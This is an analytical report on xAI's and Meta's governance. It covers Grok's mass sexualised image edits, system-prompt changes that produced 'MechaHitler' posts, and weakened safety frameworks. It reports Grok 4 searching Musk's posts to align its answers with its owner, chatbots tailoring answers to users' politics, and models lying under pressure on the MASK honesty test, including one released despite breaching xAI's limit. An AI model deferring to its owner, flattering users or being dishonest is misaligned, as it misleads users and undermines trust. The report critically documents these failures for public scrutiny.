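Later that month xAI built its image-editing tools into X for anyone with an account. By then the company had months of evidence about how people would use them. Users had complained publicly that Grok was altering photographs of women to undress them, and one June post about this received more than 27 million views. The worker on the image generator had often seen such requests since the spring and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. The estimate is one person's impression, but it is hard to see how the company could have missed the problem.

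The release also contradicted existing commitments. xAI's usage policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, and X banned intimate images of people who had not consented. Musk had posted in November 2022 that removing child exploitation was "priority #1". The company left the rules in place but made it much easier for users to break them, although none of these statements had guaranteed that Grok would refuse every harmful request.

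It is difficult to judge how xAI deliberated because the company had published no procedure for reviewing a new product of this kind. The Post's account suggests that managers received warnings but that no one responsible for safety had the power to delay the launch.

### How many images Grok made

The misuse spread quickly in late December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

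CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from a total of about 4.6 million. It used an AI tool to identify sexualised images, and researchers checked by hand those that seemed to show children. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images (65% of the sample), including 101 that appeared to show children. It then assumed that the full set contained the same proportions.

A sample of that size gives a very precise figure for the total. The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes in judging ages from the images could make the estimate even less accurate.

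CCDH's count of 3 million included realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones, so many of the images would have been legal in most countries. CCDH also did not study the users' requests, and could not tell how many of the pictures were made by altering real people's photographs without their consent. Even if only a small fraction were, there would still be a very large number of victims.

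### Musk's replies and his part

Musk said in January 2026 that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This is consistent with CCDH's estimate, which included images without nudity, but it does not address most of the complaint. He also said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes cause unexpected results, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. But if Grok complied with about nine in ten requests to undress someone, users would rarely have needed to hack it to get such images.

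Musk continued to promote Grok during the scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that he appeared to encourage the trend in posts on X, boasted that Grok was reaching the top of app store rankings, and blamed slow responses on heavy usage. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December. X restricted the tool to paying users on 9 January and tightened the rules further as several governments opened investigations.

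Musk's posts are the strongest kind of evidence of his attitude once the images were spreading. They show that he knew of the criticism and still saw the publicity as at least partly a success. He also personally announced that Grok's adult settings would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States, so he was at least speaking for the company on what it would permit.

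The evidence of what Musk did before the scandal is moderately strong. Two people described his campaign for "user active seconds". CNN, citing an unnamed source, reported that he told xAI staff at a meeting some weeks before the scandal that he was unhappy with the restrictions on Grok's image generator. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok more "based", internet slang for bold and unconcerned with what others think. She was a target of abusive Grok images and is in a custody dispute with him. Her account is useful evidence that he instructed engineers directly, but it does not connect him to this feature.

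No public document or named witness shows that Musk ordered the new labelling rules or the December release. The timing supports that inference less well than it first appears to, because xAI sent out the waiver several weeks before he left his government post. He may have been directing the company from Washington, or his managers may have started the change on their own and found that he approved.

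It is safer to infer that he could have stopped the release, since he controlled the company, was often in the office and followed Grok closely. He was therefore responsible for allowing it to continue, whoever first proposed it.

### Whether another chief executive could have done the same

A chief executive with no special voting rights could have made all these decisions. Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with fictional characters, shows that a company can offer risky companions to teenagers without a founder like Zuckerberg or Musk in charge. Its two founders left for Google in August 2024. Dawn reported that the company had agreed in principle to settle lawsuits in four states, including one by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after allegedly becoming dependent on one of its chatbots. By October 2026 the company was in bankruptcy, and the attorneys general of Tennessee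 and other states still had concerns about its safety practices (Tennessee Attorney General, 2026).

Character.AI is an imperfect comparison to Meta because companion chatbots were its whole business. Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising and could have delayed its companions at little cost.

A chief executive would also have needed to keep the job afterwards, and Zuckerberg probably would have, even with equal voting rights. WTOP (2026) reported that the jury's penalty was less than a fifth of what the state had sought and that Meta's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading after the verdict. Two months later, an estimated 79% of the votes not controlled by Zuckerberg backed keeping him as a director. Musk's investors did not seem alarmed either. xAI announced on 6 January 2026, while the images were spreading, that it had raised $20 billion, although the investors had presumably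 agreed to most of it earlier.

Ordinary commercial motives could also explain much of what happened. Meta wanted people to use its new companions, and xAI was far behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at Berkeley, told the Post that AI companies in general were loosening limits on realistic images of real people as they tried to show user growth. Yet the largest developers had usually kept strict limits on editing pictures of people while competing for the same users. Competition alone probably doesn't explain why xAI went so much further.

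Founder control may have made more difference to how the companies treated the warnings. An executive who could lose his job has good reason to listen when his head of child safety and his head of policy both object, because their emails could later become evidence against him. Parental controls would have been an easy precaution that let Meta launch the companions anyway and pass part of the responsibility to parents. Zuckerberg needed that protection less than most chief executives, so of all these decisions, going without parental controls is the one his voting power most plausibly explains, although the evidence of his part in it is thirdhand.

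## Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI would need a good deal of retraining to undo what Grok learned from sexual material in 2025. Grok's political answers were much easier to change. Between February and July 2025, people at xAI edited Grok's system prompt at least five times in ways that altered what it said about politics, not counting the times they took an edit back. xAI said that staff had made the February and May edits without permission. The July edits came after Musk had complained in public about Grok's answers and promised to change them.

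### How a prompt edit works

A system prompt is mostly ordinary prose. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of detecting ideological shifts in chatbots, reproduces the one xAI used for Grok 4. Part of the prompt lists subscription plans and explains where to send people who ask about prices. Another line allows Grok to ignore a user's attempt to force a partisan answer to a political question and give a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead.

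In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains what AI can do, says that editing a chatbot's instructions can change its behaviour without a full update. Retraining takes far more work. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual stages. A developer first trains the model to predict text, then trains it on questions paired with good answers. In the last stage, the model writes several answers to each of many thousands of questions, people rank them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kind they preferred. To shift a model's politics this way, a company has to write new guidance for the rankers, collect their rankings, run the training and test the result.

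Changing instructions quickly is risky because even a short instruction can have effects that nobody intended. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". They predict words that fit the instruction and the rest of the text they are given, so a line about one subject can change answers about another.

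Other developers also edit their prompts often. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a line in the prompt for Anthropic's Claude stating that Trump is president, which the model could not have learned from its older training data. xAI's edits attracted attention because some concerned Musk or subjects on which he had strong opinions.

### February and May 2025

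In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Grok had been naming both men as leading sources of misinformation on X. xAI blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and removed the line. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, wrote that the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation.

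xAI had an obvious interest in blaming someone other than Musk, and outsiders could not check the story. If it is true, Musk didn't order the edit, but he may still have been the reason for it. An employee who protects the owner's reputation on their own initiative has probably guessed what the owner would like.

Removing the line didn't fully restore the old answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok's replies to the same questions stayed softer. In tests that April, it no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have adjusted the model another way, but Grok also searches X and the web when it answers, so its replies can change because it finds different posts. When someone asked for more openness about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin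 replied, "Good point".

After the next edit, Grok spent several hours on 14 May answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. People got such replies when they asked about a baseball player's salary, a picture of a dog or the renaming of the streaming service HBO Max.

On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this was a side effect of the edit, which had reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. But that wording came from Grok, and chatbots often invent such details. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions on both subjects.

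xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not name the person. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". By xAI's own account, then, both edits were undeliberated.

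Many people suspected Musk of making the May edit. He is from South Africa, had often shared similar claims and posted several more just after the incident. But this is inference from timing and opinion, the weakest grade of evidence. The American government had also just given refugee status to dozens of white South Africans, so the subject was in the news. And xAI called the edit "unauthorized", which describes an edit by an employee better than one by an owner who could authorise any edit, unless xAI chose the word to protect him.

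### Musk's complaints and the July edits

In June 2025 an X user complained that Grok had described right-wing political violence as more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR noted that this had been true since at least 2001. Musk nevertheless accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He spoke of using Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". He also invited X users to send in "divisive facts" for Grok's training, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists this invitation among his public statements.

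Those plans required retraining, and xAI changed the prompt first. On Friday 4 July, Musk posted that the company had "improved @Grok significantly". *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reported that xAI added new lines to its published prompt at 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday. xAI now instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. In a May version, xAI had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media.

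By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It made insinuations about a Jewish surname, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", it named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into further posts. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims that day, about two days after adding it, and by the afternoon Grok had stopped posting text on X.

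Most early reports blamed Sunday's edit. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who closely follows xAI's published prompts, did too until xAI published its own explanation. The company blamed different instructions, including the line "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this wording had never appeared in the prompts xAI had made public. He also quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, the edit set off the posts only because xAI's safety training was looser.

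On 8 July, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" permission from Grok 3's prompt. It released Grok 4 the next day, according to PolitiFact. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok 4's own prompt still contained a similar permission. On 11 July, xAI told the public version of Grok to be more independent and "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July, it brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

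The clearest evidence of Musk's own involvement is a change to one answer. When a user asked Grok that month about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and added, "Will fix in the morning." The next day Grok answered the same question with low fertility rates, a subject that WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) linked to Musk's views.

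Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes Grok's political changes mainly to fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. An overnight change to one answer looks more like a prompt edit. Either way, Musk said he would change the answer before the change appeared, which is the best grade of evidence that the decision was his.

Musk's part in Sunday's edit is slightly less certain. He had complained about Grok's use of the media and announced an improvement, but his posts do not show that he chose or approved the wording. Still, he objected before xAI changed the instructions, which fits the idea that policy followed the founder's views. Ordinary commercial pressure would hardly explain why Grok should present birth rates as a concern.

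### Grok 4 and Musk's posts

When users asked Grok 4 for its view on a controversial question, it also sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering, although nothing in its prompt told it to. Willison documented a search for anything Musk had written about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. Grok did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

Willison's explanation was that Grok had information about who made it and who owned xAI. xAI similarly said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

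On 15 July xAI added a line telling Grok that its answers should come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". This edit, made as quickly as the others, reduced Musk's influence on the answers, so not all of xAI's changes that month favored his opinions. xAI made a second edit that day because Grok, when asked for its surname, had been searching the web and repeating the jokes it found about "MechaHitler".

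### The New York Times test

In September 2025, The New York Times published a test of how much xAI's edits had changed Grok's politics. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*, reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, which lets other software use the model directly, and placed xAI's old system prompts before the questions to recreate how Grok would have answered at different dates.

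Changing the prompt changed Grok's answers. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that data associated the left with more violent incidents. When asked about gender, it said with the 8 July prompt that there were potentially infinite genders. With the 11 July prompt, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

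By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times article, as quoted by FlowingData, a site about statistics and graphics. The Times saw this as a possible limit on Musk's control of Grok.

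The reporters also put the questions to the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This suggests that in the summer of 2025 most of Grok's political difference from its rivals came from these instructions, which xAI could rewrite at any time, rather than from training.

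The headline count is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 21 of the 41 answers moved right, 14 moved left and the rest did not change. If each move were equally likely to go right or left, at least 21 of the 35 would go right about one time in six. The count also ignores how far each answer moved. The individual answers are more convincing because several changed in the direction of xAI's new instructions, including one on the point Musk had complained about.

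Replaying prompts also cannot recreate everything that users saw. The public bot reads the posts around a question and searches for recent material, which can change its answers. Testers can replay only the instructions they have. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on lines that did not appear in its published prompts, so a replay of those prompts would omit the lines it blamed. The results also do not show who ordered any of the edits.

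### Later measurements

In autumn 2025, Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in their normal public form. Of the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass compared with a 2024 study. But a quiz by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, classified Grok as an "establishment liberal". Brookings warned that such quizzes oversimplify political beliefs, and Grok's differing results lend some support to that warning.

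*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played scenarios lasting several turns. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), Grok averaged about −8, which was not statistically different from zero, while the other seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok's scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models, so its average combines answers well to the left and well to the right. The Times had found a similar split between topics.

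In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six models on more than two dozen policy questions (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It used the API with its own neutral prompt asking for short answers, so the test did not include xAI's public instructions. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones.

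Nine months earlier, the Times had found almost no difference between unprompted Grok and its rivals. The two tests used different questions and different versions of Grok, so the comparison is rough. But it is consistent with xAI having moved some of the slant from the prompt into the model's training, where people who read the published prompts could not see it.

In the Post's results, Grok gave only right-leaning answers on trans rights, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* interpreted this as a sign of deliberate intervention. That is plausible, but the choice of training data could have the same effect without an order about trans rights.

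Timoneda tested whether chatbots change their answers to suit the user. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk before asking their question. On abortion, Grok 4.3 agreed with conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers, whereas Grok 3 had accommodated both groups. Timoneda notes that Grok's average position stayed flat between the two versions, so a test that gives a single left-right score would not have shown the change.

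Claude also treated users unevenly. On abortion, it answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and rarely answered anyone else, though it did not adopt their views. Grok was unusual in also accommodating the user on gun control, a subject on which the user had expressed no opinion.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, studied a bias closer to that of the February 2025 edit. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. xAI's models were more favourable to xAI than to the other companies, by 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total partiality. Models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI also favoured their makers, while those from Meta, Google and Alibaba showed no clear bias. Founder control doesn't explain this pattern very well, since Anthropic and OpenAI have no controlling founder and Meta does.

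Grok's politics also affect people who never ask it a question. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its model, with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives the example of an Ohio abortion law. Wikipedia reports the law neutrally, while Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling the governor who signed it "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so they may repeat such wording to their own users. Musk has also said that a light version of Grok will take over X's recommendations.

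### xAI's defence

xAI says that Grok is politically neutral and that rival chatbots are the biased ones. In March 2026 a spokesperson told Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". On this view, the edits corrected a left-wing bias that models pick up from their training data.

By most measures, chatbots lean left. In the Post's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for DeepSeek's model, 43% for Claude and 40% for Grok. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. It had earlier told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias, which mainly shows how much the results depend on how bias is defined. Still, enough studies have found a left-leaning bias that a developer could reasonably try to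 correct it.

Other evidence makes it doubtful that neutrality was xAI's main aim. A Manhattan Institute report from early 2025, before the July edits, ranked Grok a close second to Gemini for lack of political bias. By this measure, Grok had less bias to correct than almost any competitor. Gemini later presented both sides in 93% of its answers in the Post's test, so a developer can get much closer to balance than xAI did with Grok.

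In February 2026 Musk also praised Grok as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" about whether America is on stolen land. Grok had answered "No", while ChatGPT and Claude eventually answered "yes" and Gemini called the question complex. Grok's answer may be right, but it takes a side on a disputed question rather than giving a balanced view.

Some of the July changes concerned matters of fact. Which side committed more political violence is largely a factual question, and Musk objected to an answer that the evidence supported. If xAI had been correcting errors, it could have published them with the evidence against them. Instead, it gave Grok general instructions to distrust the media.

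### What became of the promises of May 2025

After the "white genocide" incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The commitments were unusually specific, and outsiders could check at least the first.

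xAI did publish the prompts. At the time, *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* found that xAI and Anthropic were among the very few large AI companies to do so. Publication had real benefits. Reporters could read the edit of 6 July within days, and testers could replay old versions instead of guessing what they contained.

But the public record was incomplete by July, when xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on lines it had never published. Willison pointed out that staff copied prompts to the site by hand, and urged xAI to publish each new one automatically. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was accidentally revealing the instructions for several characters. xAI had instructed one of them to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controlled the world.

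In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page still listed 2 September as the date of the last change to the prompts, although the company had released a new model, Grok 4 Fast, in between. The prompts may not have changed, but readers of the page could not tell, which is a serious weakness in a promise of transparency. In July 2026, xAI published the instructions for its coding tool, Grok Build, after users discovered that the tool had been uploading their private files. The company had also become more open in response to a scandal in May 2025.

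It is harder to judge whether xAI kept its promise to monitor Grok around the clock. In July, Grok stopped posting text on the same day that its antisemitic posts drew wide attention, so someone was watching by then. But if a round-the-clock team existed, it did not prevent a long series of these posts. That night, xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it, a precaution it could have taken after May.

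Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone reviewed the July edits. Either xAI skipped the review and broke its promise within two months, or the reviewers approved instructions that xAI soon had to withdraw. In any case, the promised review was a check on employees, and Musk could overrule the reviewers. When he promised to fix an answer by the next morning, he decided the outcome before anyone could have reviewed the wording.

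## Revisions to published safety frameworks and open-release promises

A safety framework mainly governs whether a company releases a model at all, whereas a system prompt shapes the answers of a model already in use. xAI published four versions of its framework between February 2025 and June 2026, and Meta published two. xAI set two numerical limits on the models it would release, broke one within a week and later dropped both. Meta had promised to stop developing its most dangerous models, but replaced this with a promise to develop them under precautions. In the same month, it released a leading model without publishing its weights.

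### xAI's draft and the missed deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI, Meta and other developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks and follow them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta published a complete one on 3 February. xAI (2025) had only a draft, dated 10 February, and promised an updated version within three months.

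The draft committed xAI to very little. In a copy dated 20 February, xAI (2025) listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills but gave each threshold as "X%", with an example value for X. The example for a test of practical virology was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test, and the best models already scored 35.4%. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's results stayed within the thresholds. At the example values, Grok would have had to refuse or fail many questions that other models could answer.

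The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". According to xAI's December 2025 disclosure, Grok 4 began training around September 2024, so the draft would not have covered it. The draft also would not have covered the two smaller models xAI released in August and September 2025. The first model on xAI's list that began training after the draft was Grok 4.1.

The three-month deadline passed on 10 May 2025. TechCrunch reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (2025) that xAI had not acknowledged the deadline on its official channels. In *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, Çelebi (2025) credited The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, with noticing the lapse. xAI published the new version on 20 August, 102 days late. Gallagher's article for The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*,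 put the delay at six months, which is about right if counted from the Paris summit.

In July, between the deadline and the new version, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) quoted Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called this "reckless" and a break with the industry's best practices. Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could easily confirm that the report was missing.

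xAI gave no reason for the delay, though the small size of its safety team may be explanation enough. Musk controlled the company and could have hired more people or insisted on the date, but no public evidence connects him to the delay.

### Two limits, and a model that exceeded one

In the August version, xAI (2025) dropped the exemption for existing models and set two limits for deployment. The first required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a private biology and chemistry set, which also included harmless questions. xAI had written the set with SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks.

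The second limit used MASK, a public test of honesty. Testers ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it. xAI required a rate below 50%, the same figure it had given as an example in February.

xAI said it planned to add more limits. It also weakened other parts of the text. In February it had written that if it learned of an imminent catastrophe it "would" immediately notify the police and "would" shut down a dangerous system. In August it wrote that it "may" do these things. It removed the sentence that made safeguards adequate only within the thresholds, along with a set of proposed tests for whether a model valued power or resisted correction. A reader who saw only the August version would have noticed two new numbers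 and none of these losses.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the company's new programming model. xAI released the model anyway, writing that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use a programming model widely as a general assistant. The card did not mention the 50% limit.

The framework contained no exception for programming models. On the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat and said it had therefore run most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control may be greater with programming agents because they act on computers as well as answer questions. Drew reported the release as a violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

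xAI had one possible defence. In every version up to then, it had allowed for cases in which the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks shown by a particular test. It could have argued that this was such a case, but it did not.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and that the framework reduced risk very little. If so, releasing the model probably did little harm. The release is still good evidence about how durable such promises are, because keeping this one would have required only a delay or some extra training for a fairly small model. xAI did publish the figure, which made it easier for critics to show that it had broken its own rule.

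The next model came close to the limit on one setting and exceeded it on another. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, describes a model that can reason step by step or skip reasoning to answer faster. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, the dishonesty rate was 47% with reasoning and 63% without. Gallagher reports a rate of 49% for the reasoning version of the later Grok 4.1. xAI may have trained its models until they just passed, or the two results may be just under the limit by chance.

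### The versions of December 2025 and June 2026

xAI (2025) published its third version on 30 December, two days before a California law requiring such documents took effect. It kept both limits and still only planned to add others. It adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, whereas xAI had previously focused on more than 100 deaths. It also promised to review risks such as a model evading oversight before using the model widely inside the company. "Risk owners", the staff responsible for reducing each risk, would carry out periodic audits, so they would partly be checking their own work.

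xAI repeated in this version that it monitored Grok's public replies on X and responded rapidly to risks. By then, users were already making sexualised images with Grok in large numbers. xAI's statement concerned the severe risks in the framework, which do not include such images. The framework did not cover Grok's political answers either, so even perfect compliance would have prevented few of the scandals xAI had been through.

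xAI (2026) rewrote the document much more thoroughly in the version that took effect on 30 June. It took much of the vocabulary and procedure from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | No limit | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | Same | No figure |
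| Dishonesty on MASK | Example only: below 50% | Below 1 in 2 | Same | No figure |
| Tests identified by name | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shutting down a dangerous system | "would" | "may" | "may" | "may" |
| Anonymous staff reports with protection from retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Large-scale manipulation as a risk | No | No | No | Yes |
| Full risk assessment at least once a year | No | No | No | Yes |

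The new version has advantages. xAI included a new risk, that people might use a highly persuasive model to cause large-scale harm. Besides the yearly assessment, it listed events that may prompt a smaller one, such as a serious incident or an updated model. It had previously aimed to protect its models from theft by "a motivated non-state actor", and now also promised to plan for state-sponsored attackers and its own employees. It made testing a condition of public release and removed the passage that let benefits outweigh a bad test result.

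But xAI now promises to release a model only if its risks are "acceptable", without publishing any figure for what it would accept, so critics can no longer make comparisons like the one between 71.9% and 50%. The change also fits badly with the Seoul commitments, in which, as Gallagher describes them, companies promised to identify risk thresholds that would trigger particular precautions. xAI does refer to thresholds and "risk tiers" in the June text, so it may have figures that it keeps private or shows only to regulators.

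xAI continued to run similar tests. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, includes sections on a version of MASK and on refusing requests about weapons. Outsiders can therefore still follow some of the results, but xAI no longer says publicly what result would stop a release.

The two limits lasted just over ten months. xAI published no list of changes, gave no reasons for removing the limits, and did not identify who approved the new text. It may have decided that fixed scores on old tests had become a poor guide to danger, which would be a respectable reason. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. This gave xAI a less respectable reason to remove the limits, since a company that has already broken one is less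 exposed to fines if it has none.

That incentive would be much the same under any ownership. Musk's role in the revision is undocumented, and he did not hint at it publicly as he did before the changes to Grok's prompt. The revision looks more like lawyers preparing for European and American rules than Musk changing his mind, although that is also an inference.

### What Meta promises at the highest risk level

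Meta's revision is easier to follow because the company included a list of changes. Both versions sort models into three levels by how much they could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) labelled the top level, "critical", as "Stop development". Version 2, dated 7 April 2026 and renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changed that label to "Develop with Mitigations". It also changed the middle level's label from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

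Meta's old promise to stop was weaker than its label suggested. Meta would pause work on a critical model while it looked for precautions and checked whether other obstacles to a catastrophe remained. If it found such an obstacle, it could add it to the framework and move the model to a lower level. Otherwise, it would not resume development until it had identified adequate precautions.

The new promise is in some ways stronger than its label suggests. Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only after it has finished its risk assessments, put precautions in place and confirmed that they work. The old text required it only to identify precautions. Meta also acknowledges that keeping such a model secure could require access limits that are incompatible with active development. In practice, work might stop under either version.

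Meta also lowered the bar for calling a model dangerous. Under version 1.1, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without it. This test could exclude almost any model if a competitor had a similar one. Under version 2, a model is critical if developing it further could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, even if other tools could do the same. Meta kept the older test for some risks from releasing a model.

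In the definitions in Version 1.1, Meta also limited the framework to models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, although it wrote elsewhere that matching them was enough. Under the narrower reading, a company that had fallen behind its competitors would have had no models covered by its own framework. Version 2 covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in a dangerous area.

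Meta added loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks and promised to publish a report on each major release and a description of how its models should behave. It also introduced numerical standards, nearly three months before xAI removed its own. For example, a model that has crossed the risk threshold must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions whose answers could help someone make a biological weapon, or at least 40% of the time when testers use known tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may change them. It also sets a minimum of 40% on MASK, which is probably looser than xAI's former standard if the figure refers to honest answers.

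Meta removed its plain statement that there are models it would stop building. In the table of risk levels, it now says that development may proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere in the document, it sets the stricter condition that precautions must reduce the risk to the lowest of the three levels. Staff under pressure to finish a model could reasonably prefer the first wording.

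Meta wrote in version 2 that it would justify each update in the list of changes. In the list for version 2, Meta describes its changes, including the replacement of "Stop", but doesn't explain why it made them. The list does let readers see the weakening without comparing two long documents, and xAI didn't give readers that help. Two months earlier, Anthropic, which has no controlling founder, had dropped a similar promise to pause, so Zuckerberg's voting control isn't needed to explain Meta's change.

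### Whether anyone could refuse the founder

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta left the decision to release a model to "a leadership team", without saying who belonged to it. In version 2, it named the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who together assign each model's risk level before precautions are applied. Meta says in one passage that either of them can approve a release, but in another that every release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, so a disputed release probably needs the Chief AI Officer's approval.

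The chief executive has no role in the procedure, and the document does not mention Zuckerberg. If Meta follows the procedure literally, Zuckerberg would need the Chief AI Officer's consent to release a model. Both officers also have to confirm changes to the framework.

But both are employees. Zuckerberg recruited the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, in 2025 and, as chief executive, can replace him. Wang also leads the laboratory that builds the models, so he has his own reasons to want them released. Meta's board has general oversight of products and legal compliance, but the framework does not require the board to approve any model, and Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on it. An officer who refused Zuckerberg would be relying on him to respect the procedure or to fear a public resignation.

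Staff who think Meta is breaking the framework can report it anonymously under a procedure the company was still developing. Reports go to an internal governance team and to the same two officers. Meta promises not to retaliate, which may encourage people to speak up, but the Chief AI Officer would be among those receiving any complaint about him.

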